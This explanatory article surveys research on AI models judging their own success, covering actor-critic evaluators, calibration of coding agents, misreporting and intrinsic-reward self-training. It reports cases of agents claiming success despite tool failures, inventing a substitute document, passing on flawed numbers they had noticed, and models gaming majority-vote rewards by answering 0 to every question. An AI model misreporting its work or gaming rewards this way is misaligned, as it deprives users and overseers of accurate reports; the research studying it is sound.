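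Suppose the coding model works on `nthroot_mod` in three steps and gets a reward of 1 if the hidden tests pass, with γ equal to 1.

| Step | V before | Reward | V after | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the file with the faulty function | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| Deletes a check that other code relies on | 0.7 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| Submits the patch, and the tests fail | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |

The program can score the first two steps before any hidden test runs. If it uses δ as the advantage in the policy-gradient update, opening the right file becomes more likely even though the attempt failed. An outcome-only method with the same baseline of 0.5 would give all three steps an advantage of −0.5. The three errors also sum to −0.5, because each intermediate estimate is added once and subtracted once.

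The critic learns from the same errors. With a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate for the start rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.52, even though the attempt failed, because this update reflects only the first step. Its estimate after the bad edit falls from 0.4 to 0.36, and over many attempts the lower estimate spreads back to earlier steps. The critic's estimates ultimately come from the grader, and they can be badly wrong early in training. Many programs therefore blend the two approaches by adding later errors, at a reduced weight, to each step's own error. If each further step counts half as much as the one before, the first step scores 0.2 − 0.15 − 0.1 = −0.05.

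The actor can act without the critic, so developers often discard the critic after training. The system then loses the critic's estimates, unless the actor and critic shared part of a network or the actor has learned something similar.

### Planners that keep their evaluator

Other systems need a value function to choose their actions. The agents in the boxes experiment learned by Q-learning, a method that estimates the future reward for each available action. Apart from occasional random moves, they took the action with the highest estimate.

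AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, does this on a larger scale. Its network takes a position and produces a list of promising moves and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, a search procedure follows many possible lines of play, uses the network to evaluate the positions they lead to, and picks the move that comes out best. A coding system can do something similar by generating ten patches and submitting the one that a learned scoring model rates highest.

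These systems choose among actions using an internal standard, which is what an internal objective requires. But people designed the procedure that compares the options, and training supplied only the estimates. The systems show that a trained evaluator can direct behaviour, but not whether training a single network on hidden tests would produce both the evaluator and the comparison procedure.

### Scores as inputs

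A system can also receive its scores directly. *Meta-reinforcement learning* trains a network on many related tasks to learn new ones quickly, and in a common design each input includes the network's last action and the reward that followed. In each game, for example, the network might choose repeatedly between two slot machines. One pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the better machine changes from game to game. An ordinary policy-gradient update adjusts the weights over thousands of games. Afterwards the weights stay fixed, but the network still tries both machines and settles on the better one, because its internal activity records recent results.

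Here the reward changes the weights during training and is a piece of information during each game. A high number is good only because of how the training program uses it. If the program had fed in the negative of each reward, the network would have learned to repeat whatever preceded a low number. Sheneman and Hintze say the same of animals, for which even food is only a signal until some evolved mechanism treats it as a reward.

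Language models can use scores in a similar way without special training. If a prompt lists five earlier attempts with a mark out of ten for each, a model can write a sixth that resembles the better ones, because it was trained on plenty of text in which nine out of ten is better than three. The weights do not change, so the effect lasts only while the list is in the prompt. Even one bit of feedback can help, as it did when Cuadron and Gupta told models only that verification had failed.

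Coding models that run tests produce much of this information themselves. On the SymPy task, a model could call `nthroot_mod` with the numbers from the complaint, see that 0 is missing from the result, edit the function and call it again. The Python interpreter computes the result, but the model decides what to check and what counts as a good answer. Its check would show that the missing zero was back but would not detect the two other faults that the hidden tests cover, because nobody told the model about them. This example does not show how accurately models judge their work from such evidence.

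### Learned objectives

In all these cases, people fix the score at the outermost level. Some researchers have tried to move more of the scoring inside the system. Since 2018, several projects have used an outer training loop to learn the loss function, or the learning rule itself, instead of writing it by hand. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, points out that the outer loop still scores the result by performance on an outside task. Without that, the learned loss could become meaningless, for example by giving every output the top score. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) uses survival as the outside test. Its simulated populations updated their reward function from within and adjusted to new challenges as these arose.

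Gershman proposes going further, with agents that choose their own goals. The agent picks a goal, which gives it a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise, and then learns to reach it. A *subjective function* ranks the possible goals by a measure that depends on the agent's own state. His main candidate is the expected sum of future temporal-difference errors, which by the same cancellation as in the three-step example equals

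U = V − V̂,

where V is the reward that the agent's policy would really bring and V̂ is the agent's current estimate of it. If the agent's estimate for a goal is 0.2 and the true figure is 0.7, U is 0.5, and the goal is attractive. Once the estimate catches up, U falls to 0 and the agent moves on. An impossible goal with an estimate of 0 also scores 0. The agent would gain nothing by declaring every situation rewarding, because its estimates would soon rise to match.

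However, the agent can't look up V, so it has to predict which goals will turn out better than expected. Gershman offers the idea as a theory with some support from psychology, and says it is not yet a practical algorithm. It also doesn't escape Batali and Grundy's regress, because although the agent chooses its goals, a designer chose the rule it uses to rank them.

### Can an evaluator be separate from behaviour?

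Most of these designs assume that one component can judge while another acts. In *"Value Signals" and Adaptation*, Rohde and Di Paolo tested this assumption on a simulated two-wheeled robot. They evolved it to drive towards a light and to produce a signal showing how close it was. The robot had only two sensors, left and right, and each could register only whether light was present, but the evolved signal still followed the distance closely.

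The signal was about 0.8 when only the left sensor detected light, about 0.5 when both did, and about 0 otherwise. This rule worked because the robot turned right until its left sensor detected the light, approached almost in a straight line, and then circled with the light on its left. Light on the left alone therefore usually meant that the robot had arrived.

Rohde and Di Paolo then kept the evaluator fixed and evolved the robot's three connections from sensors to motors, using the robot's own signal as the fitness score. Within 50 generations, the robot was avoiding the light. Its new movements still kept light on the left sensor and off the right, but this pattern no longer indicated that the robot was close to the light. Rohde and Di Paolo call this change *semantic drift* and conclude that the judgement had never depended on the evaluator alone.

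They accept that a separate evaluator can work if its designers fix in advance what its inputs mean, but they think this makes it too rigid for unforeseen situations. Their robot is an extreme case, with two crude sensors and an evaluator that nothing corrected once the behaviour began to change. An actor-critic method partly avoids this problem because new rewards from the grader keep correcting the critic as the actor changes. Those corrections stop when training ends, so a planner that keeps using a fixed value function can choose badly when its search reaches situations where the old estimates are no longer accurate.

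## How well current models judge their own success

A released coding model usually has no critic attached, but a user can still ask it how likely its patch is to work. The answer is a *self-evaluation*. To test self-evaluations, researchers compare many of them with results the model did not have, such as those of hidden tests.

### Calibration and discrimination

An agent is a model that works through a task by calling tools over many steps. If an agent gives each of ten tasks a 30% chance of success and succeeds at three, its estimates are *calibrated*, meaning they match its actual success rate. But because all ten estimates are the same, they don't help anyone decide which results to check by hand.

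*Discrimination* is how well estimates separate successes from failures, whatever their average level. Another agent gives 90% to the three tasks that succeed and 60% to the seven that fail. Its average estimate is 69%, much higher than its actual success rate of 30%, but someone who accepted only the patches it rated above 75% would accept all three successes and none of the failures.

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower is better. For the agent that always says 30%, it is

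(3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.21,

and for the agent that says 90% or 60%, it is

(3 × 0.1² + 7 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.255.

The uninformative agent gets the better score because the Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination, so researchers often report a separate measure of each. To compute *expected calibration error* (ECE), they group similar estimates, find the gap between the average estimate and the success rate in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half.

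| Estimates | Average estimate | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30% | 30% | 0.21 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 90% on successes, 60% on failures | 69% | 0.255 | 0.45 | 1 |

Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. A developer can use past results to fit a curve that converts each stated probability into a more realistic one, for example by turning 60% into nearly 0. A curve that always rises keeps the estimates in the same order, so it can't improve discrimination. If a model gives the same number to good and bad patches, the developer needs other information to tell them apart.

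### From factual questions to coding tasks

Much of this research builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, which Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022. They had models answer a question and then estimate the probability that the answer was true. They also trained models to estimate P(IK), the "probability that I know", from the question alone. The larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. Their P(IK) estimates partly generalized to new kinds of question but were less well calibrated there.

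Kaddour and colleagues extended this to multi-step work with P(IS), the "probability that I succeed". They used 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, where the average repair changes 107 lines of code across about four files. GPT-5.2 Codex solved 35% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 27% and Gemini 3 Pro 22%. For each task, another copy of the same model estimated the chance of success before, during or after the work. Copies estimating beforehand could explore the code but not change or run it. Those estimating during the work read the record so far, and those estimating afterwards read the finished patch.

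| Model | Actual success rate | Average estimate after the work | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |

All three models were far too confident, and none was good at telling which patches would pass. Seeing the finished patch did not help, and may have hurt. The differences between the two AUROC columns are too small to be statistically significant with 100 tasks, but they all go in the same direction. In one task, adding a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser, the copy that saw only the code estimated a 45% chance of success, because the patch would depend on an exact name that it couldn't look up. After the work, the reviewing copy found the patch's logic sound and gave it an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

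Faulty tests could explain part of the gap, since OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken. But even if the tests wrongly rejected a correct patch on every broken task in the sample, the true success rates would be at most 65%, 57% and 52%, still below the models' estimates.

Confidence usually fell during a task. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success was 58% a quarter of the way through and 17%, below its real success rate, at three quarters. The drop was not informative, because it was about as large on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed.

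Asking the reviewing copy to look for bugs lowered its estimates and improved calibration. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, at about twice the cost per task. GPT's estimates fell by 11 or 12 points whether the patch was good or bad, so the request did not help it tell them apart. Fitting a curve to GPT's ordinary estimates reduced ECE much further, to 0.01. Claude and Gemini lowered their estimates more for bad patches than for good ones, which suggests they found real faults, but this difference was not statistically significant.

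Asking another model for a second opinion helped little. When the three models predicted success or failure in advance, they all agreed on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of these unanimous predictions were right.

### Acting on the estimates

A model's estimate of its own success matters most when the model can decline a task. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports tests of GPT, Claude and Llama models on 1,140 short Python tasks. The researchers asked each model for its chance of success before it attempted a task, and switched off extended reasoning so that it could not solve the task first. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail.

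They then offered each model a series of nine contracts. A model that accepted one gained $1 if its program worked and lost $1 if it did not, and it learned the result before the next offer. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could do half of them, which means accepting or refusing every contract would earn nothing on average. A model with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract offered.

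By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half of those it was offered, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and earned roughly nothing. Sonnet had become more cautious but no better at telling which tasks it could do. Its existing ability to tell them apart was enough to make a profit once it was more cautious. All the models made roughly rational decisions given their own estimates of their chances of success, so their losses came mainly from overconfidence.

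In a third experiment, Barkan and colleagues had ten models work on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and estimate their chance of success after every tool call. Only four of the ten were significantly better at telling which tasks they would solve after finishing than after the first step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, whereas Kaddour and colleagues had found that Claude's estimates fell. The two studies used different Claude models and different set-ups. Barkan and colleagues questioned the model that was doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues showed the unfinished record to another copy of the model, which may have given low estimates simply because the work was incomplete.

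### Whether newer models do better

Barkan and colleagues found that newer or larger models were not generally better at judging their own success. The Claude family was an exception: its more capable models were less overconfident and better at distinguishing tasks they would succeed at from tasks they would fail. On the longer tasks, models with extended reasoning judged their own success no better than models without it.

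Later evidence is mixed. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) is mainly about whether agents can manage their working time, but it also reports preliminary experiments in which agents scored their own work. Each agent had to rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation, then predict its own score out of 100 on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by 20 points on average and often predicted scores near 80, even for failed attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, sometimes predicted a score in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50.

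Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its score, typically by more than 10 points. It predicted 86 for two attempts that scored 99.5 and 96.7. This apparent reversal of the usual overconfidence might only mean that the work had improved while the estimates stayed much the same. A model that always predicts about 85 is overconfident if it scores 65 and underconfident if it scores 97. This explanation also fits one hard case, in which Opus 5 and Sol were asked to rebuild the programming language PHP. Both correctly judged that the work had gone badly but still predicted about 70, and the real scores were 7 and 14.5.

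*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the most recent models by having them control a simulated person doing household tasks. Eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, each attempted 100 tasks, such as finding some bread, eating it and lying down. At each step the model received an image and a description of what was visible, and reported which of the task's requirements it had met and how sure it was. The simulator sometimes interfered, for example by making the person drop the bread.

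All eight models overestimated their progress late in a task, by between 10.6 and 22.0 percentage points. Early in a task, a model that reports no progress is usually right, but later it has to check which steps worked and whether the results of earlier steps still hold. In one case, a person dropped some bread, and the model took the empty hand to mean that the bread had been eaten, although the person was still hungry and the bread was visible on the floor. When a model wrongly reported progress and also changed its forecast of the final result, the forecast became more optimistic and less accurate.

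The models' confidence was still informative. After each task, they reviewed what they had achieved and gave a probability that the review was right. These probabilities had AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.86. The figures are not directly comparable with those of Kaddour and colleagues, because they measure how well the probabilities separate accurate reviews from inaccurate ones, rather than successes from failures. Yang and colleagues also fitted a correction curve for each model and type of report, which improved calibration in every case.

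Within a model family, the supposedly stronger model was not always the better judge of its own success. GPT-6.1 Terra did better than GPT-6.1 Sol, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did better than Claude Sonnet 5.5, both at the tasks and at judging how well they had done them.

The evidence of improvement is clearer on factual questions, where a model can decline to answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a report published with the model, says that Sonnet 5 answered 26.5% of questions wrongly on a test covering 41 subjects, compared with 35.0% for its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. The published scores imply that the share of right answers fell by only about 2 points, from roughly 49% to 46.9%. Sonnet 5 declined more questions, and this comparison suggests that it would have answered most of the additional ones wrongly. However, recalling a fact is much simpler than repairing software,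 and some of the change may have come from differences in what the two models knew.

Newer models can often do more, but their estimates of their own success have not reliably improved to match. *AgentTime* tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on managing their time, but its results on self-scoring come only from earlier models.

### When checking is easier than producing

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding the factors of 8,633 takes some searching, but one multiplication confirms that 89 × 97 is right. Similarly, a program such as Lean can check every step of a formal mathematical proof. If a model's proof passes, the model has very strong evidence that the proof is correct, and the main remaining doubt is whether the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

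The SymPy task is partly like this. To check a proposed root x, a model only needs to raise it to the power n, divide by p and compare the remainder with that of a. It can also test the whole function on small cases. If p is 17, there are only 17 possible remainders, so a short program can try them all and compare the list of roots with the output of `nthroot_mod`. The model would learn much more by repeating this for many small values of a, n and p than by reading the patch. The reviewing copies in Kaddour and colleagues' study could not run code, so the study does not show how well a model judges a patch it can test thoroughly.

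Checking a claim is harder when it covers more cases than anyone can try. A function can return the right output for a thousand inputs and still fail on another. Finding the input that exposes the bug can take as much skill as writing the code.

A model may also lack the standard it needs to check its work, as it does for the two complaints missing from the SymPy description. If it misunderstood a request, it is likely to write a test based on the same misunderstanding.

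### Privileged access or an outsider's reading

A model might estimate its own success from internal states that do not show in its text, much as a person knows about their own headache in a way that an observer does not. Or it might judge its work from the text alone, as any competent reader would.

One way to test whether a model has privileged access to information about itself is to see whether it predicts its own behaviour better than another model does with the same information. In a 2024 paper, Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own answers in hypothetical situations, and a second model to predict the first one's answers from the same examples. The first model did better on simple tasks, which suggests some privileged access, but not on more complex ones.

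A 2026 study by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic tested introspection more directly. Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity that a concept produces inside a model, added this pattern while the model was doing something else, and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. Because Lindsey planted the pattern, the model could not have inferred it just by reading its earlier text. The best models detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and almost never reported one when none had been added. Lindsey concluded that models have a limited and unreliable awareness of their own internal states.

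This ability could help a model report how uncertain it was when it wrote a line of code, but it would not establish whether the line is right, because a model can be wrong without any internal sign of doubt.

A fresh copy of a model is a less independent reviewer than it seems. A standard language model computes its internal activity from its weights and the text it is given, so a copy with the same weights and the full record of the work, including any hidden reasoning, will reproduce essentially the same activity. The reviewing copies in Kaddour and colleagues' study, however, received only the task, the code and the patch, so they lacked whatever else the original had worked out.

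*AgentTime* tests a different kind of self-knowledge, whether agents can tell how long a task has taken. In a preliminary study of 200 runs in each of two coding programs, agents estimated their own running time. In Claude Code, Anthropic's program, the estimates correlated with the true times at 0.86, while a simple count of the events in the transcript correlated at 0.91. In OpenAI's Codex, the figures were 0.48 and 0.52. In the main experiments, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko gave models a transcript rebuilt from the record of a finished session, and the models' estimates stayed largely the same. When the researchers removed the time information from the transcript, GPT-5.6 Sol's typical error grew fivefold. Agents therefore seem to judge elapsed time mostly from evidence that an outsider could also read. The same may be true of success, but these experiments did not test it.

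### Misjudging and misreporting

A model that wrongly reports success may have misjudged its work, or it may have had good reason to think the work had failed and reported success anyway. The user gets the same false report either way, but the remedies differ, because a model that misjudged its work needs better evidence or judgement, which a model that misreported it may already have.

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes 200 tasks in which something necessary was missing or broken. In one type, the agent had to answer a question using a file, but the researchers had disabled the tools for reading it. An honest agent would report the problem. GPT-4.1 failed to do so in 27.5% of cases, the lowest rate among the 11 models tested, and Kimi K2 in 97.5%. In another type, the agent could not download a document it was supposed to analyse, and some agents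 wrote a fake version and used it as the source.

Guo and colleagues count a case as deception when the agent's final report implies more success than the record of its work supports, whether or not the agent recognised its failure. But the tools returned error messages, so these agents had much clearer evidence of failure than a coding model has when its patch fails a hidden test.

Anthropic found a more direct sign of misreporting in its tests of Sonnet 5. Researchers gave the model data to analyse, along with code that mishandled some of it, for example by treating a broken measurement as zero. A good response would correct the result or warn the user. When the model did neither, it had usually noticed that the logic was questionable but reported the numbers anyway. Sonnet 5 did slightly worse on this test than Claude Opus 4.8, but better than earlier models.

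Another test, MASK, asks a model what it believes and then pressures it to say something else. Sonnet 5 contradicted its stated belief in 3.1% of cases, compared with 13.3% for Sonnet 4.6. The test is designed to separate misreporting from misjudging, so a model that repeats a false belief it sincerely holds does not count as lying.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports progress. OpenAI chose coding tasks that tended to produce misleading final messages, such as false claims to have run a test. On these tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol gave misleading messages four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. When a task required a search tool that was not working, Sol was ten times as likely as Astra to leave the problem out of its final message. These ratios do not show how often either model misleads people in ordinary use.

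To get a more typical sample, OpenAI had both models continue 54,218 past coding tasks by its staff in a simulation. A monitoring model flagged minor misbehaviour, a category that includes overstating confidence and claiming too much success, in 13.6% of Astra's continuations and 19.5% of Sol's. Astra showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol, so its lower rate of misbehaviour may not carry over fully to real work.

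The improvement is not uniform. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false.

These findings do not show that most false reports of success are deliberate. A model that gives its patch a 73% chance of working and then writes that the bug is fixed has overstated its certainty, but its main error is the 73% estimate itself. Misreporting is easiest to establish when the model's reasoning, or its answer to a separate question, shows that it noticed the problem.

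### Training better estimates and honest reports

Developers can train a model to give better estimates with a *proper scoring rule*, a rule under which a model gets the best expected score by stating the probability it really has reason to hold. The Brier score is one. Suppose a patch has a probability p of passing, and the model states a probability q. The expected squared error is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

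The first term on the right does not depend on q, and the second is smallest when q = p. If a patch has a 35% chance of success, stating 35% gives an expected penalty of about 0.23, and stating 73% gives about 0.37.

Some scoring rules that look reasonable don't reward accurate estimates. If the penalty were the absolute difference between estimate and outcome, without squaring, the expected penalty would be p + q(1 − 2p), where p is the patch's chance of success and q is the model's stated estimate. The model would then do best by stating 0% for any patch with less than an even chance of success and 100% for any patch with more than an even chance.

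A reward based only on the Brier score has another flaw. A model could submit a patch that is certain to fail, state 0% and get a perfect score. Damani and colleagues (2025) avoid this by adding a reward for correctness. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the total is

reward = c − (q − c)².

A model that states its true chance of success, p, has an expected score of p − p(1 − p) = p². A patch with a 60% chance of success therefore scores 0.36 on average, and one with a 35% chance scores about 0.12, so the model gains both by writing better patches and by stating accurate probabilities. Damani and colleagues found that this training greatly improved calibration without reducing accuracy, while ordinary training on correctness alone made calibration worse.

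Here too, the model learns to evaluate itself from an outside score, because c comes from a grader. After training, it can give estimates on tasks that nobody grades, but it has learned to predict that grader's scores. If the SymPy task were part of the training, the model would learn to give an estimate near 0% for a patch that fixed only the missing zero, even though such a patch satisfies the description. As a model gets better at predicting a flawed grader, its estimates may reveal less about what people wanted.

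OpenAI's *confessions* method, published in December 2025, addresses misreporting. After the main answer, the model writes a second message stating which instructions applied, whether it followed them, and where it was unsure or took a shortcut. A grader scores this confession only for honesty, and the score does not affect the reward for the main answer. If a coding model had made its patch work only for the three numbers in the complaint, admitting this would improve its confession score without lowering its reward for the patch. If admissions did lower that reward, training would favour models that did not admit their shortcuts.

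In OpenAI's tests on a version of GPT-5, the model often admitted in its confession to faults that the main answer had hidden, and training made these admissions modestly more common. The method depends on a grader that can tell an accurate confession from an inaccurate one. A model can also admit only to what it has noticed, so the model that thought damaged LED boards belonged in the fridge could have written a sincere confession without mentioning the mistake.

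## Training a model on its own judgements

Damani and colleagues' calibration training still relied on a grader with access to the correct answers. Supplying such a grader is often the part that takes the most work, because someone has to write a reference answer or a set of tests for every task, and nobody can do that for an unsolved problem. Researchers have therefore tried using an *intrinsic reward*, which is computed from the model's own outputs with no outside check of correctness. In most experiments, this works surprisingly well at first, sometimes as well as training with correct answers, but then the model gets worse.

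### Four intrinsic rewards

A language model writes a response one token, or piece of text, at a time. At each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program running it picks one. Some intrinsic rewards measure how concentrated these probabilities are. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) collects the main formulas.

*Self-certainty* is the average distance between the model's probabilities and a uniform distribution, which treats all tokens as equally likely:

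self-certainty = (1/T) × Σₜ KL(U ‖ pₜ), where KL(U ‖ pₜ) = −(1/V) × Σᵥ ln(V × pₜ(v)).

Here T is the number of tokens in the response, V is the size of the vocabulary, pₜ is the model's distribution at step t and U is the uniform distribution. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It is zero when they are identical. With a vocabulary of two tokens, an even split scores 0 and a 90–10 split scores 0.51.

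*Negative entropy* also rewards concentration:

negative entropy = (1/T) × Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) × ln pₜ(v).

On this measure the even split scores −0.69 and the 90–10 split −0.33. A variant averages the log probabilities of only the tokens the model wrote. None of these formulas involves what the tokens mean, so a model that confidently writes "no solution" gets the same score whether or not a solution exists.

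*Majority vote* compares several responses to the same question. If the model writes N responses, the reward for a response y is

r(y) = 1 if y ends in the most common of the N final answers, and 0 otherwise.

The model can also score its own responses, so that r(y) is the score it writes when asked to assess y. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys such methods. In one, Self-Rewarding Language Models, a model writes several responses to a request, scores each one, and is then trained on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. A successor, Meta-Rewarding, also has the model compare its own judgements, so that training covers its scoring as well as its answers.

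### One round of majority voting

The SymPy bug can be turned into a maths question: for which whole number x from 0 to 16 does x⁵ leave the same remainder as 289 when divided by 17? The right answer is x = 0, which the faulty function misses. Suppose a model makes ten attempts. Four end in "no solution", as the function did, three end in the right answer, and three end in different wrong numbers.

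Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, set out the training step:

1. The program picks a batch of questions, and the model writes several responses to each. In their experiments a batch had 16 questions with 32 responses each.
2. The program extracts the final answers and finds the most common one for each question. Here "no solution" wins with four votes.
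3. Each response that gave the winning answer gets a reward of 1, and every other response gets 0.
4. The program makes one ordinary policy-gradient update with these rewards.

Under GRPO, the average reward for this question is 0.4. Each "no solution" response has an advantage of about +1.22, and each of the others has about −0.82, including the three that were right. Grading against the correct answer would have given the right responses an advantage of about +1.53 and the rest about −0.65. The two procedures differ only in which answer the program treats as correct, so they give identical rewards whenever the right answer wins the vote.

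### Why voting sharpens

To find out where repeated rounds lead, He and colleagues work out what would happen if each round's update went all the way to its best possible result. The program is trying to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_old),

where π_old is the policy before the update and π the policy after it. The penalty strength β sets how much it costs to move away from the old policy. The best policy is

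π*(y) = π_old(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. This follows from rewriting the quantity to be maximised as β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*), which is highest when π and π* are the same.

With a majority vote, the exponential is e^(1/β) for responses that end in the winning answer and 1 for all others. If p is the winning answer's share of responses before the update and p′ its share afterwards, Z cancels out of the odds:

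p′/(1 − p′) = e^(1/β) × p/(1 − p).

Each full update therefore multiplies the odds of the winning answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, the shares in the example change as follows.

| Answer | Start | After 1 update | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No solution" (wrong) | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| 0 (right) | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The calculation does not depend on which answer is correct. If the right answer had started with a share of 0.40 and won the vote, it would also have risen to 0.93. This effect, called *sharpening*, makes the answers a model already favours more probable but adds no information about which are right. Confidence rewards have a similar effect. If the reward is the logarithm of a response's total probability and β = 1, a full update squares every response's probability and rescales the results, so odds of 4 to 3 between two responses become 16 to 9.

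He and colleagues prove that, under repeated majority voting, the winning answer's share approaches 1 and the remainder shrinks geometrically at the rate e^(−1/β). They assume that the same answer wins every vote and that every update raises its share.

Either assumption could fail. With shares of 0.40 for "no solution" and 0.30 for the right answer, the right answer would get more votes in about 28% of groups of ten, so chance could change the winner early on. In groups of a thousand this would almost never happen. A share that keeps rising could also level off below 1 if the updates become too small. The table shows the fastest case, because actual training takes a single gradient step per round, which covers only part of the distance to the best policy.

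The calculation also measures the penalty from the latest policy in each round. If the penalty were measured from the original model instead, the winning answer's best share with β = 1 would stay at 0.64 as long as the same answer kept winning. In practice the penalty is often too weak to limit how far training moves the model. Shafayat and colleagues set its strength to 0.001, which would allow a single full update to multiply the winning answer's odds by e^1000.

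### Early gains and later collapse

He and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on about 17,000 maths problems, using majority votes in one run and correct answers in another. At first, the model trained on votes did at least as well as the other on problems from three maths competitions. As training went on, its votes became increasingly unanimous while its accuracy fell. The researchers also tested five intrinsic rewards, varying the batch size, the number of responses, the randomness of sampling and the penalty strength, and nearly every setting ended in decline. The most stable setting they found collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

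They then trained the model on 25 problems, one per run, with a reward for low entropy. Only 3 runs changed whether the model's preferred answer was correct, two from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. In the other 22, training just made the model more confident in its original answer.

The rewards also fail in different ways, which their formulas help to explain:

- A reward equal to the response's total probability made responses too short. Each further token multiplies the total by a number below 1. At 0.9 per token, a response of 10 tokens scores 0.35 and one of 100 tokens scores 0.00003.
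- Rewards based on average entropy led to repetition, because a response can bring down its average by repeating words that are easy to predict.
- Self-certainty and majority voting declined most slowly. He and colleagues think self-certainty is a less aggressive target than raw probability, and a vote depends only on the final answer, so padding or trimming the text does not help.

Across seven models, He and colleagues found that those which took longer to collapse under majority voting also gained more from ordinary training on correct answers, which suggests that the time to collapse partly reflects what a model already knows. Training on 32 or 128 problems did not cause collapse within 600 steps, but training on 512 or more did. For one run, the researchers chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong, and its scores on other competition problems still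 improved. They suggest that the model memorised answers to the few problems without much change to its general behaviour.

### The same answer to every question

Sharpening alone would make the model give, on every attempt, the answer that used to win the majority vote. Majority votes are usually more accurate than single attempts, so accuracy would rise and then level off. Accuracy can collapse only if training also changes which answers win the vote.

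This can happen when the model gives the same answer to everything. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) warned in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could exploit a majority vote by answering 0 to every maths problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out more generally that, because the reward depends only on agreement, a model can earn the maximum by giving one fixed answer to every prompt. Their maths model, with 7 billion weights, improved for about 400 to 600 steps on one set of problems and then collapsed. After that, it responded to every question with essentially random text followed by nearly the same final answer.

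Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, describe a model with 3 billion weights that they trained on science questions. By step 846 it had settled on 0 as its final answer regardless of the problem. Asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water to get a certain concentration, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams, then answered 0. Asked about the top speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. All of its attempts agreed, so each got the full reward.

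The theorem on sharpening does not cover this case, because it assumes that the winning answer to each question stays the same and it treats each question separately. A real network uses the same weights for every question, so encouraging an answer to one question can make that answer more likely on others. Once the model sometimes answers 0 to many different questions, and 0 starts to win some of the votes, each win encourages the model to answer 0 more often.

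In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, only models with extra mathematical training maintained their performance when trained by majority voting, and training on self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. They partly remedied the problem with majority voting in a Llama model with 3 billion weights, which did much better if it had first been trained on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked solutions that included the reasoning. Training on final solutions without the reasoning did not have this effect.

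### Confidence rewards for code

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared four confidence rewards with ordinary training on test results. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 6,753 programming problems and evaluated it on LiveCodeBench, a separate set of problems. The model scored 15.4% after 100 steps of training on test results. With an entropy reward, it scored slightly higher after 30 steps, at 16.6%, but did not keep improving. With a self-certainty reward, its score had fallen to 9.3% by step 200.

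All four confidence rewards shortened the model's responses, from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or fewer by step 100, while the model trained on tests still wrote about 5,300. Most of the lost text was reasoning that harder problems need. People had chosen these rewards because confidence tends to go along with correctness, but training raised confidence for right and wrong programs alike, so it became a poorer guide to which ones worked.

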